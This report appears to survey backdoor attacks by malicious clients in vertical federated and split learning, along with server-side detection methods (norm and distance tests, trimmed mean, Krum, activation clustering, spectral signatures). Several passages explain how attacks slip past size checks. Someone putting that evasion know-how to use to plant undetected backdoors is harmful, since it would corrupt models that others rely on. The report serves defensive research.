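# Detecting backdoors in split and vertical learning from the embeddings that parties send

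## Split models, their embeddings, and how a backdoor gets in

Vertical federated learning (VFL) lets organisations that hold different facts about the same people train one predictive model without pooling their records. Each organisation runs its own part of a neural network on its own data and sends only the output, a vector called an embedding, to a server. The server combines the embeddings and makes the prediction. *VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives credit evaluation as an existing use, in which a bank can judge an applicant better with transaction data from a shopping platform or billing data from a telephone company.

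Keeping raw data private also makes it easier for a dishonest participant to hide a backdoor, a rule that makes the model output a class the attacker chooses (the target class) whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) is present. Without the trigger, the model is meant to behave as usual, so an ordinary accuracy test may not reveal the backdoor. The server cannot inspect the participant's data or its part of the network, but it does receive the embeddings, which may contain signs of the backdoor.

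### One training step and one prediction

*Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that wants to predict the underwriting risk of applicants. The insurer has a risk label for each past customer but few other facts about them. A maker of wearable devices has their activity data, and a clinic has their health records. The insurer acts as the server and runs the top model, the part of the network that makes the prediction. The wearable maker and the clinic are clients, and each runs a bottom model. Before training, the three match their customer lists, typically with a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the customers they have in common.

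One training step then runs as follows.

1. The insurer picks a batch of customer numbers and sends it to both clients.
2. Each client looks up those customers and feeds their data through its bottom model. For a given customer the wearable maker computes $e_1 = f_1(x_1)$ from the activity data $x_1$, and the clinic computes $e_2 = f_2(x_2)$ from the health record $x_2$. Both send their embeddings to the insurer.
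3. The insurer joins the two vectors end to end into a joint embedding $E = [e_1, e_2]$ and feeds it to the top model $g$, which returns a prediction $\hat{y} = g(E)$.
4. The insurer compares $\hat{y}$ with the true label $y$ through a loss $L(\hat{y}, y)$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. It adjusts the top model to lower the loss. It also works out the gradients $\partial L/\partial e_1$ and $\partial L/\partial e_2$, which describe how the loss would change if each embedding moved a little.
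5. Each client receives the gradient for its own embedding and uses it to adjust its bottom model.

The cut layer is where the network divides between the bottom models and the top model, and the embedding is what crosses it. Some papers call the embedding "smashed data". In Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, an embedding has 100 numbers for tabular data and 512 for images.

When a new person applies for insurance, the parties repeat the first three steps and stop, because there is no label yet from which to compute a loss or gradient. The top model still needs a vector from every client, so each prediction gives every client another chance to send a manipulated one.

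At this point the insurer has seen the labels, the embeddings and its own top model, but no activity data or health records. The wearable maker has seen its own records and embeddings and the gradients that came back, but nothing from the clinic. Zhao and colleagues point out that nobody has to tell the wearable maker what the model predicts, or even how many classes there are.

A party can learn a little about the labels from the gradients it receives. Customers with the same label tend to get similar gradients, because similar corrections would improve the model's predictions for them. Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, use that similarity to guess which samples share a class with a single sample they already know. In their system the server holds some features as well as the labels, but the five steps are essentially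 the same.

### "Split learning" and "VFL"

The literature uses these two names inconsistently, and the confusion can hide a real difference in what an attacker is able to do.

Papers differ on how split learning relates to VFL. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) says that VFL "adopts a split-learning architecture", though it also mentions a peer-to-peer kind of VFL that does not split the model. Bai and colleagues call the system above "vertical split learning" and treat it as a form of VFL. A recent defence paper, *ProtoGuard-SL* (2026), uses the same phrase in its title. *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) also names the system in its title. *SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses "split learning" and says that it differs fundamentally from VFL. However, its appendix describes both as dividing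 the data by features, and distinguishes split learning as cutting a single model between client and server. The VFL attacks it tests cut the model in the same way, so this distinction does little to separate the two.

A more serious ambiguity is that "split learning" can also refer to setups that face a different threat. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) applies the term to setups in which a malicious client can alter labels as well as features, as can happen when clients hold different samples rather than different features of the same samples.

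This report uses "split learning" for the technique of training one network in pieces held by different parties, and "VFL" for settings where the parties hold different features of the same people. Unless otherwise noted, VFL means the kind built as a split network, with only the server holding the labels. "Server" refers to what some papers call the active party or host, and "client" to the passive party or participant.

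### Why the trigger starts out on the target class

In a textbook backdoor attack, the attacker controls some of the labelled training data. To make a model classify any image containing a small white square as an aeroplane, for example, the attacker pastes the square onto pictures of dogs and relabels them "aeroplane". This is usually called a dirty-label attack.

The wearable maker cannot change a customer's label. It can send any vector for customer 4,071, but the insurer pairs that vector with its own record, where the customer is still labeled "high risk."

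Suppose the wearable maker wants the model to answer "low risk" whenever the trigger is present. If it attaches the trigger to high-risk customers during training, the top model learns, if anything, to associate the trigger with "high risk", the opposite of what the attacker wants. Bai and colleagues call a trigger in that position "nugatory". The attacker has to attach it to customers whom the insurer already labels low risk. The same pattern then appears repeatedly in one part of the top model's input, always with the label "low risk", so training encourages the model to use the pattern as a shortcut. This is a clean-label attack, and *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) concludes that VFL is open to no other kind.

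During training, the wearable maker attaches the trigger to applicants whose label $y$ is the target class $t$. At prediction, it attaches the trigger to a high-risk applicant, for whom $y \neq t$, because nobody gains from a trigger on an applicant who would pass anyway.

This asymmetry matters for detection because, during training, the poisoned embeddings all carry one label. The server knows every sample's label, though not which class is under attack. The poison rate within the attacked class is therefore higher than the rate over all samples. If 50,000 past customers fall into ten equally large risk bands, a poison rate of 1% over all samples means 500 poisoned customers. They all belong to one band of 5,000, so the rate within that band is 10%. Xuan and colleagues and Dou and colleagues both use 1% of all samples. Cho and colleagues raise the "poisoning budget" of an attacker who knows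 the labels as far as 90%, on data sets that include some with ten classes. With ten classes of equal size, a clean-label attacker can poison at most a tenth of all samples, so the 90% figure makes sense only as a share of the target class. Comparisons that overlook this difference can be off by a factor of ten.

The second effect appears at prediction, in how the parties' embeddings fit together. During training, a triggered embedding from the wearable maker is paired with a clinic embedding of a customer who really is low-risk. At prediction, a similar triggered embedding is paired with the clinic's embedding of someone who is ill. The top model was trained on few or no such pairs, and Cho and colleagues built their defence on this difference.

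The attacker must find members of the target class without seeing labels, so the published attacks assume some outside knowledge. Bai and colleagues and Xuan and colleagues assume one known sample of the target class, while Naseri and colleagues assume a small auxiliary set of labelled data. A real client may not have even that much. The attacker can send arbitrary vectors at both stages but cannot alter the labels, the top model or the other clients, and the server is honest. Most experiments have one malicious client, though Cho and colleagues allow several if they are less than half of the participants.

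### What the attacks leave behind

*ProtoGuard-SL* divides the attacks into data-level ones, which put the trigger into the client's raw features, and representation-level ones, which alter the embedding after the bottom model produces it. The server receives only embeddings, so the two types differ for it mainly in the pattern they leave in those embeddings. Most of the attacks that defence papers still test against date from 2023 and 2024.

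VILLAIN, the attack of Bai and colleagues, adds a small vector to the embedding. If $e$ is a customer's unmodified embedding, the server receives roughly $e + v$, where $v$ is very similar for every triggered customer. According to Cho and colleagues, the shift falls on the dimensions in which the client's embeddings already vary most, and its size is a multiple of their usual standard deviation. Triggered customers share this shift but still differ from each other about as much as they did before. The shift is not quite constant, because the attack varies its strength and leaves out parts of it at random. Bai and colleagues reported an average attack success rate above 90% at a 1% poison rate over six data sets.

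He and colleagues replace the embedding of every triggered customer with the same vector $v$, so the wearable maker's contribution retains none of the customer's own data. Real customers have slightly different activity data, which makes a group of identical embeddings unusual. According to Zhao and colleagues, though, the attack keeps the size of $v$ within the largest values seen among clean embeddings. Dou and colleagues also test what they call the "Fu attack", which infers labels with a known method and then replaces the embedding with a fixed vector of alternating ones and minus ones. This attack also leaves a group of identical embeddings.

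Two unrelated attacks from 2023 are both called BadVFL, and both put the trigger in the raw features. Cho and colleagues test the one by Xuan and colleagues, while Dou and colleagues test the one by Naseri and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues test both and mark the Xuan attack with an asterisk.

In the version by Xuan and colleagues, the trigger is a white square in the middle of an image or an extra word in the middle of a film review. It passes through the bottom model like any other feature, so the server receives a genuine output of that model, and there is no reason to expect the trigger to shift every sample's embedding in the same way. Before adding the trigger, the attacker swaps the local features of the target-class sample for those of another, randomly chosen sample, so that the trigger is the only thing the poisoned samples reliably share. In the insurance example, the wearable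 maker would send an embedding based on a stranger's activity data while the clinic sent one based on the right patient's record. The swap therefore leaves its own trace, because the clients' embeddings already fail to match during training and not only at prediction. On four data sets, the attack reached success rates between 93% and 99% at a 1% poison rate.

The other BadVFL, by Naseri and colleagues, departs from the target-class rule by placing the trigger on training samples of a different class, the source class. The attack pulls the embeddings of those samples toward the embeddings of the target class. The server still labels these samples as the source class, but the attack can work despite the argument about labels above because the attacker's own bottom model learns to send anything with the trigger into the region where target-class embeddings lie. The top model then classifies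 embeddings in that region as it normally would. The trace is a group of samples that the server has labelled as one class but whose embeddings from this one client look like those of another. With two parties and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the attack succeeded 85% of the time for randomly chosen source and target classes, and ordinary accuracy fell by 4%. A better choice of classes raised the success rate to 89%, with a 5% fall in accuracy.

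The strength of an attack seems to depend on where the trigger enters. In Zhao and colleagues' tests on satellite images, attacks on the embedding tended to be stronger than attacks on the raw features, whether the attacker supplied half of the top model's input or only a sixteenth. They suggest a plausible but unproven explanation, that a trigger in the raw features weakens as it passes through the bottom model.

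Most later attacks are variations on these. Shen et al. (2025), in *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, switch selected poison samples to disrupt the learning of ordinary features, which is similar to the swap described above. Despite the paper's title, Zhao and colleagues list the attack among those that need some knowledge of the target class. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a backdoor without any trigger. This is harder to detect with a test that looks for a trigger's trace among the training embeddings, because such a test assumes that the attack used a trigger.

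### What the server can inspect

During training, the server receives every client's embedding of every sample, along with the sample's number and label, and it receives new embeddings on each pass through the data. It can store and compare these embeddings, change them before they reach the top model, and alter the gradients it sends back. For instance, the insurer could take all customers labeled "low risk", ignore the clinic's embeddings, and check whether the wearable maker's embeddings fall into two groups. A client could not check another client this way because it sees only its own embeddings.

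At prediction, the server has less information than in training. It has one embedding from each client for the applicant, the top model's output, and whatever it kept from training, but no label. The insurer can't check whether the wearable maker's embedding is unusual for a high-risk applicant, because it doesn't yet know whether the applicant is high-risk. It can compare the embedding with those of all past customers, or with those of the class the model just predicted, though in an attack that is the class the attacker chose. It can also compare the clients' embeddings with one another.

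If the attack took place during training, the stored embeddings from training contain it, and Zhao and colleagues argue that a realistic defender has no set of embeddings known to be clean. Some well-established tools are also less effective in VFL. Neural Cleanse, a method from ordinary image classification, searches for an input pattern that would push a model toward a given class. In VFL the server can run it only on low-dimensional embeddings, not on the images behind them, and Naseri and colleagues observe that this makes it less sensitive to the trigger.

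If the server suspects a sample during training, it can leave that sample out. At prediction time, it can refuse to answer or try to repair the embedding. It cannot simply drop the wearable maker, because the top model was built for three parties and a missing input would normally mean rebuilding the system. Much of the defence literature therefore tries to restore the correct prediction as well as raise an alarm.

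### Scoring an attack and a detector

Four measures recur, and an example with ten applicants, all truly high-risk, shows how they work. The wearable maker attaches its trigger to five and leaves the other five unaltered.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test samples that the model assigns to the target class. If the model classifies four of the five triggered applicants as low-risk, the ASR is 80%.

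Suppose a detector gives each of the wearable maker's ten embeddings a suspicion score. The triggered ones get 9, 8, 7, 5 and 2, and the clean ones get 6, 4, 3, 1 and 0. The insurer flags any embedding that scores 6 or more. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered embeddings that the detector flags, here three of five, or 60%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean embeddings that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Both rates depend on the threshold. Lowering it to 2 raises the TPR to 100% and the FPR to 60%.

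ROC-AUC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold varies. This area equals the probability that a random triggered embedding scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counted as half. In this example, there are 25 pairs of one triggered and one clean applicant. The triggered applicant scores higher in 21 of them (five each for the scores 9, 8 and 7, four for the 5, and two for the 2), so the ROC-AUC is 21/25, or 0.84. An uninformative score would have an ROC-AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect one would have an ROC-AUC of 1.

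The ASR can overstate an attack's success if it counts test samples that already belong to the target class. The ten applicants were all high-risk, so every triggered applicant classified as low-risk was a success for the attacker. Some papers also put the trigger on samples from the target class, which a model that ignores the trigger will still assign to that class. Zhao and colleagues average the ASR over all true classes, including the target, so a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score one divided by the number of classes. One attack in their results has an ASR of 33.33% on a data set with three classes and 5.56% on one with eighteen, which is what a trigger with no effect would be expected to produce.

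A defence can lower the ASR without restoring the correct predictions. If the insurer had three risk bands, a defence might change the prediction for a triggered high-risk applicant from "low" to "medium". The attack would count as a failure, but the prediction would still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report utility recovery, which measures how well the defended model restores the correct predictions on triggered samples.

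None of the detection measures accounts for how rare triggers are, which can make a detector look better than it is. If the insurer had 1,000 applicants instead of ten, with triggers on ten of them, a detector with the same 60% TPR and 20% FPR would raise six true alarms and 198 false ones.

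## Tests of size and distance

The insurer's simplest check is whether an embedding is unusually large or unusually far from what the same client normally sends. The check requires no labels and no comparison between clients, so the insurer can run it during both training and prediction.

### Norm, largest coordinate and distance from a centre

The norm of an embedding $e = (a_1, \dots, a_d)$ is its length, $\|e\|_2 = \sqrt{a_1^2 + \dots + a_d^2}$. The embedding's largest coordinate, ignoring sign, is $\|e\|_\infty = \max_k |a_k|$. For example, $(3, -4, 0)$ has a norm of 5 and a largest coordinate of 4.

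A third measurement is the distance $\|e - m\|_2$ from a typical embedding $m$. The server can use the mean of past embeddings as $m$, or the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. The median is safer when some past embeddings may be poisoned, because a few very large vectors can shift the mean a lot but barely move the median.

To turn a measurement into a test, the server picks a threshold, usually a quantile of past values. If the insurer flags every embedding whose value is above the 99% quantile, it flags about 1% of clean embeddings, provided new customers resemble old ones. With 50,000 past customers, that is 500 false alarms.

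### A shift of four standard deviations in 512 dimensions

An artificial example shows what these tests can miss. Suppose the wearable maker's clean embeddings have 512 coordinates, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The trigger adds a fixed vector of length 4, which moves every triggered embedding four standard deviations in one direction. The insurer sets each test's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%.

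The squared norm of a clean embedding averages 512, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$. The trigger raises that average by $4^2 = 16$, or half a standard deviation. To flag 1% of clean embeddings, the insurer needs a threshold of about 589 on the squared norm (24.3 on the norm). Only about 3.5% of triggered embeddings exceed it.

If the insurer knows the trigger's direction, a unit vector $u$, it can compute $u \cdot e$, which averages 0 for clean embeddings and 4 for triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. About 95% of triggered embeddings exceed the threshold of 2.33.

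The trigger is equally strong in both tests, but the norm also adds up the random variation in 511 directions that have nothing to do with the trigger, and that variation hides the shift. With 100 coordinates instead of 512, the norm would include less of this variation, and the test would catch about 12%.

How well the largest-coordinate test works depends on how the trigger spreads its shift. Any of a clean embedding's 512 coordinates could be extreme by chance, so the threshold has to be about 4.27. If the whole shift falls on one coordinate, that coordinate averages 4 and exceeds the threshold fairly often. If the trigger spreads the shift evenly, each coordinate moves by only $4/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.18$, and the test does little better than flagging embeddings at random.

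| Test at 1% FPR | Shift in one coordinate | Shift spread over all 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Largest coordinate | 40% | 1.3% |
| Projection on the right direction | 95% | 95% |

The insurer does not know the right direction in advance, so the last row is an upper limit on what it could achieve with a better test.

Larger shifts are much easier to catch. The norm test would catch 95% of triggered embeddings if the shift had a length of about 12 instead of 4. A trigger can reach that length by moving only nine coordinates by four standard deviations each, since $\sqrt{9 \times 16} = 12$. The largest-coordinate test would catch about 99% of those embeddings. Whether size tests are useful in practice therefore depends on how large a shift an attacker needs.

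### Trimmed mean and Multi-Krum

Defence papers often include two methods from ordinary federated learning as baselines. In that setting, the clients hold different samples with the same features, and each sends the server a gradient for one shared model. The server normally averages these gradients. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single malicious client can make the average equal any vector it chooses. Researchers call a client that may send anything "Byzantine".

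If five clients send one-coordinate gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 50, the ordinary average is 10.86, far from what the four honest clients sent.

The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Dropping one value at each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, which average 1.13. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the trimmed mean together with the coordinate-wise median.

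Krum, the method of Blanchard and colleagues, picks one client's vector instead. With $n$ clients of which at most $f$ are malicious, the server gives client $i$ the score

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|V_i - V_j\|^2,$$

where $V_i$ is the vector the client sent and $N(i)$ contains the $n - f - 2$ vectors nearest to it. The lowest score wins. In the example $n = 5$ and $f = 1$, so each value is compared with its two nearest neighbours. The value 1.0 scores $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$, the value 1.3 scores 0.13, and the value 50 scores more than 4,700. Krum picks 1.0.

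Restricting the sum to near neighbours guards against collusion. If the sum ran over all clients, one attacker could send a distant vector to shift the average, and a second could send a vector equal to the new average and have it selected. Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring vectors instead of taking only the lowest-scoring one. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a slightly modified version that tolerates any malicious minority.

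Both methods assume that honest clients are trying to send the same thing. Blanchard and colleagues model honest gradients as independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, so an honest client's distance from the others is just sampling error. This assumption fails in VFL. The third coordinates of the wearable maker's embedding and the clinic's embedding have no common meaning, so trimming one against the other is useless.

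Dou and colleagues therefore compare samples instead of clients. In their version of Multi-Krum, the server combines the clients' embeddings for each sample and then keeps the joint embeddings with the smallest total distance to their neighbours. In their version of the trimmed mean, it removes the largest and smallest values in each dimension and trains on the rest. But customers are supposed to differ, and the model learns from those differences, so a customer far from the rest may simply be very ill.

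The original guarantees also protect the wrong quantity. They limit how far an attacker can move an average, but a backdoor works through individual samples. If 1% of embeddings carry a trigger $v$, the average moves by only $v/100$, yet the top model is still trained on many samples that pair $v$ with the same label.

Krum's score also loses most of its character when the server applies it to samples. Dou and colleagues train in batches of 5,000, of which about 50 are poisoned at their 1% poison rate. If the server sets $f$ to 50, it compares each sample with its 4,948 nearest neighbours, which is nearly the whole batch. For a complete batch with mean $\bar{x}$,

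$$\sum_j \|x_i - x_j\|^2 = n\|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2 + \sum_j \|x_j - \bar{x}\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every sample, so Krum ranks samples almost exactly by their distance from the mean. It therefore has the same weakness as the norm test in the 512-dimension example.

Coordinate-wise methods can be inaccurate in high dimensions, even on gradients, because an attacker can make a small, unremarkable change in every coordinate and the changes add up. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if the only assumption is that the gradients have bounded covariance, the error of the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean can grow as $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, where $\epsilon$ is the corrupted share, $d$ the dimension and $\sigma$ the spread of the gradients. The best achievable error is $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so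 at 512 dimensions the worst-case error of these methods is about 23 times larger.

Dou and colleagues showed the drawback in experiments with four clients, one of them malicious. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by ASR under the VILLAIN attack.

| Data set | No defence | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.48 |
| MNIST | 0.97 / 0.92 | 0.91 / 0.72 | 0.87 / 0.59 |
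| CINIC-10 | 0.65 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.49 / 0.45 |
| ImageNette | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.49 |

On CIFAR-10, the trimmed mean lowers the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.76 to 0.57, and Multi-Krum lowers it to 0.48. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, Multi-Krum also lowers the model's accuracy by about a third. Neither method helps much against several attackers. When three of eight clients are malicious on CIFAR-10, the ASR is 0.97 without a defence, 0.86 with the trimmed mean and 0.82 with Multi-Krum.

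A plain distance test did no better. As part of an ablation, Dou and colleagues kept only the half of the joint embeddings closest to the coordinate-wise median and trained on those. This is a drastic filter, yet the ASR under VILLAIN on CIFAR-10 was still 0.61, and accuracy fell to 0.78. When they widened the radius to spare more clean samples, accuracy recovered to 0.81 but the ASR rose to 0.67. (Their full method reshapes the embeddings before filtering them, and does far better.)

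The 512-dimension example suggests how an attack can survive the loss of half the training set. If the insurer discards the embeddings with the largest norms, using a cutoff that removes half of the clean ones, about 31% of the triggered ones remain. With 50,000 customers and a poison rate of 1%, that would leave about 155 of the 500 poisoned customers.

The norm test catches even fewer triggers if the server joins the clients' embeddings first. With four clients sending 512 coordinates each, the server has to distinguish one client's trigger from the natural variation in all 2,048 coordinates. The test would then catch about 2% of triggered embeddings, compared with 3.5% when the server examines the attacker's embedding alone, so a server that uses size as evidence should measure each client separately.

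### The stealthiness score in BVBench

Zhao and colleagues do measure each client separately in BVBench, their benchmark of August 2026, and their results are much more favourable to size tests. For each client, the server records the largest coordinate $r = \|e\|_\infty$ of every training embedding. The cumulative distribution function, $\mathrm{CDF}(r)$, is then the share of those embeddings whose largest coordinate is no greater than $r$. The stealthiness score of an embedding is

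$$S = \min\bigl(1,\; 2(1 - \mathrm{CDF}(r))\bigr).$$

A score near 1 means that the embedding looks ordinary, and a score near 0 means that it is suspiciously large.

Suppose the insurer has 1,000 past embeddings from the wearable maker, and two new ones arrive, shortened here to four coordinates.

- The first is $(0.4, -1.9, 0.7, 1.2)$, so $r = 1.9$. If 600 of the past embeddings have a largest coordinate of 1.9 or less, then $\mathrm{CDF}(r) = 0.6$ and $S = 2 \times 0.4 = 0.8$.
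- The second is $(0.3, -0.8, 3.6, 1.1)$, so $r = 3.6$. If 990 of the past embeddings are at or below that, then $\mathrm{CDF}(r) = 0.99$ and $S = 2 \times 0.01 = 0.02$.

Flagging every embedding that scores below 0.02 is therefore the same as using a 99% quantile test. Any embedding whose largest coordinate is below the median gets a score of 1, so the test would miss an attacker who sends unusually small embeddings.

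One of the score's two forms is class-conditional, which Zhao and colleagues call oracle mode. The server keeps a separate CDF for each class and compares an embedding with others of its true class. This can be more sensitive. For example, if healthy customers are more active and tend to produce larger embeddings, an $r$ of 3.6 might be unremarkable for a low-risk customer but extreme for a high-risk one. But this form requires the label, so the insurer cannot use it at prediction time.

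The label-free form uses one CDF for all classes, so it also works at prediction time. With a single CDF, the formula ranks embeddings by their largest coordinate, except that it gives the smaller half equal scores. Its ROC-AUC is therefore nearly that of the raw largest coordinate.

Zhao and colleagues found that the ROC-AUC of the score approached 1.0 for attacks with a high ASR and fell to roughly 0.6 to 0.7 when the ASR was below 20%. The label-free form did nearly as well as the class-conditional one. The correlation between their ROC-AUC values was as high as 0.98, which shows that the same attacks are easy to detect with either form, but not that both forms flag the same embeddings.

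Zhao and colleagues also examined the attack by He and colleagues, whose fixed vector stays within the largest size seen among clean embeddings, and found that a 99% quantile test easily exposed it. A vector at this limit is larger than almost every real customer's embedding, because the largest of many values is an extreme one. In the 512-dimension example, the largest norm among 50,000 clean embeddings would be about 25.6, while the 99% quantile is 24.3.

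They conclude that current attacks are either effective or stealthy, but not both. The evidence is fairly good for the attacks they tested. The 512-dimension example suggests that a trigger may have to be large to override the other clients, which could explain the trade-off. Still, this is a correlation across existing attacks, whose designers were not trying to keep this score high.

BVBench's results do not show whether the largest coordinate would expose a working VILLAIN attack, because VILLAIN failed in that benchmark. Its attack success rate was 9.99% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level for ten classes. It did little better than chance on the other data sets, with 40.87% on one with three classes and 55.27% on one with two. VILLAIN may have failed because Zhao and colleagues trained every attack under the same settings rather than those its designers chose. Dou and colleagues reported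 a 76% success rate for VILLAIN on CIFAR-10.

### A triggerless attack against a norm check

The nine attacks in BVBench do not include the triggerless attack of Liu and colleagues. This attack is harder to detect because the attacker follows the protocol throughout training and manipulates embeddings only at prediction.

Liu and colleagues tested their attack against a norm check designed to stop it. Once the model has stabilised during training, the server records the largest norm among the embeddings that each client has sent. At prediction, it replaces any embedding whose norm exceeds its client's record. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on the samples that the attacker manipulated, in a system with four clients.

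| Data set | No defence | With the norm check |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 93.97% | 0.08% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) | 86.06% | 6.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.08% | 36.47% |
| CINIC-10 | 88.54% | 62.78% |

The check almost eliminates the attack on MNIST, but on CINIC-10 the attack still succeeds in more than 60% of cases. Results on the two harder data sets varied between runs, with standard deviations of 11 and 13 percentage points, but not by enough to close the gap with MNIST. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to more varied images, which produce more scattered clean embeddings. Some of these have large norms, which raise the recorded maximum and let the attacker send larger embeddings without exceeding it. They conclude that detection based on magnitude is insufficient on complex data sets.

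That conclusion goes somewhat further than the experiment supports. A recorded maximum is about the most lenient threshold a server could choose, because a single unusual customer during training can raise it permanently. He and colleagues' attack stayed within the same limit, yet a 99% quantile was enough to expose it. A stricter threshold might have caught more of the triggerless attack too, but it would also have flagged about 1% of honest embeddings. Liu and colleagues did not test one, and they give no false positive rate for their own check. They point out that the distribution of embeddings can change between training and prediction, and that some genuine samples fall outside the expected range. If so, the false positive rate of a strict threshold would be higher than the rate estimated from the training data, and the insurer would reject or alter the embeddings of unusual but genuine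 applicants.

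## Tests that look for a separate cluster

In the 512-dimension example, the norm test caught 3.5% of triggered embeddings, while a projection onto the trigger's direction caught 95%. The insurer does not know that direction, but it may be able to infer it from the thousands of embeddings it holds from training, because the poisoned ones share the trigger. If the trigger moves them all the same way, they form a small separate cluster, and the insurer can search for that cluster instead of judging each embedding on its own.

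Researchers first developed this idea for ordinary networks, which one organisation trains on data it holds but does not fully trust. Researchers disagree about whether an effective backdoor has to leave a separate group of embeddings. The tests need many embeddings at once, so they are run during training, although the insurer could save a suspicious direction and check new applicants' embeddings against it later.

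### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a poisoned network assigns samples to the target class for two different reasons. It recognizes genuine members by the features of that class, and poisoned samples by the trigger together with the features of their original class. This difference should be visible in the last hidden layer. Their method has five steps.

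1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run the training data through it again and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the activations by class, and reduce each class to ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which looks for directions that vary independently of one another.
4. Split each class into two clusters with k-means, which places samples as close as possible to the mean of their cluster.
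5. Decide whether either cluster is poison.

The last step is necessary because k-means returns two clusters even for a clean class. One sign of poisoning is an uneven split. Clean classes split 70/30 at worst, while a class with 15% poison split 85/15. Another sign is a higher silhouette score, which measures how much closer samples are to their own cluster than to the other one. The score was at most 0.11 for clean classes and usually at least 0.13 for poisoned ones, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

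Chen and colleagues preferred a third check, which they call exclusionary reclassification. They retrain the network without the suspected cluster and then classify that cluster with the new network. If the new network assigns more of the samples to some other class than to the class they are labeled with, the cluster is probably poison. For example, when they poisoned the class of handwritten ones with zeros, the new network classified 98% of the suspected cluster as zeros.

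In a test on MNIST with 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering put 99.97% of samples in the right cluster, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw images. It also worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one varied class.

The preferred check would probably give the wrong answer in VFL. The customers that the wearable maker poisons really are low-risk, and the clinic's embeddings still show it. A model trained without these customers would therefore tend to classify them as low-risk, so the insurer would conclude that the cluster was clean.

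The poison rate matters too, because k-means makes the split that most reduces the squared distances to the cluster centers. Splitting a normal cloud of variance 1 through the middle reduces the average squared distance by $2/\pi \approx 0.64$. Splitting off a share $\epsilon$ of samples that lie a distance $\delta$ away reduces it by $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\delta^2$. For k-means to separate the poisoned group, that group therefore has to be about 2.7 standard deviations away at a 10% poison rate, but about 8 at 1%. Chen and colleagues tested rates between 10% and 33% within a class. With ten equal classes, a clean-label attacker who poisons 1% of all samples poisons 10% of the target class, which is the bottom of that range.

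Later tests were less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering struggles with subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores could not separate clean sets of images from sets containing triggered ones, and many clean sets scored higher. However, those triggers exploited weaknesses in normally trained models rather than backdoors learned from poisoned data.

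### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the two clusters with a single direction. For each class, they subtract the mean $\bar{h}$ from every sample's hidden-layer vector $h_i$ and find the unit vector $v$ along which the results vary most. Each sample then gets the score

$$\tau_i = \bigl((h_i - \bar{h}) \cdot v\bigr)^2.$$

They remove the highest-scoring samples, 1.5 times as many as they expect to be poisoned, and retrain the network from scratch. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defence for federated learning, still uses a similar score.

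The method depends on $v$ pointing towards the poisoned samples. Suppose these samples are a share $\epsilon$ of the set and their mean differs from the clean mean by a vector $\Delta$. The difference adds $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)(u \cdot \Delta)^2$ to the variance in any direction $u$. If this term is large enough, the direction of greatest variance lies close to $\Delta$.

Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if

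$$\|\Delta\|_2^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon},$$

where neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. "Separable" means that some threshold along $v$ leaves fewer than a share $\epsilon$ of the clean samples above it and fewer than a share $\epsilon$ of the poisoned ones below it. At a 1% poison rate, the condition demands a shift of $\sqrt{600} \approx 24.5$ times $\sigma$. At 10%, it demands about 7.7. Their version for a finite training set replaces the 6 with a 10, which raises the figure at 1% to about 31.6.

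Even then, the guarantee allows false alarms. If 500 of 50,000 customers are poisoned, up to 495 clean customers could still exceed the threshold.

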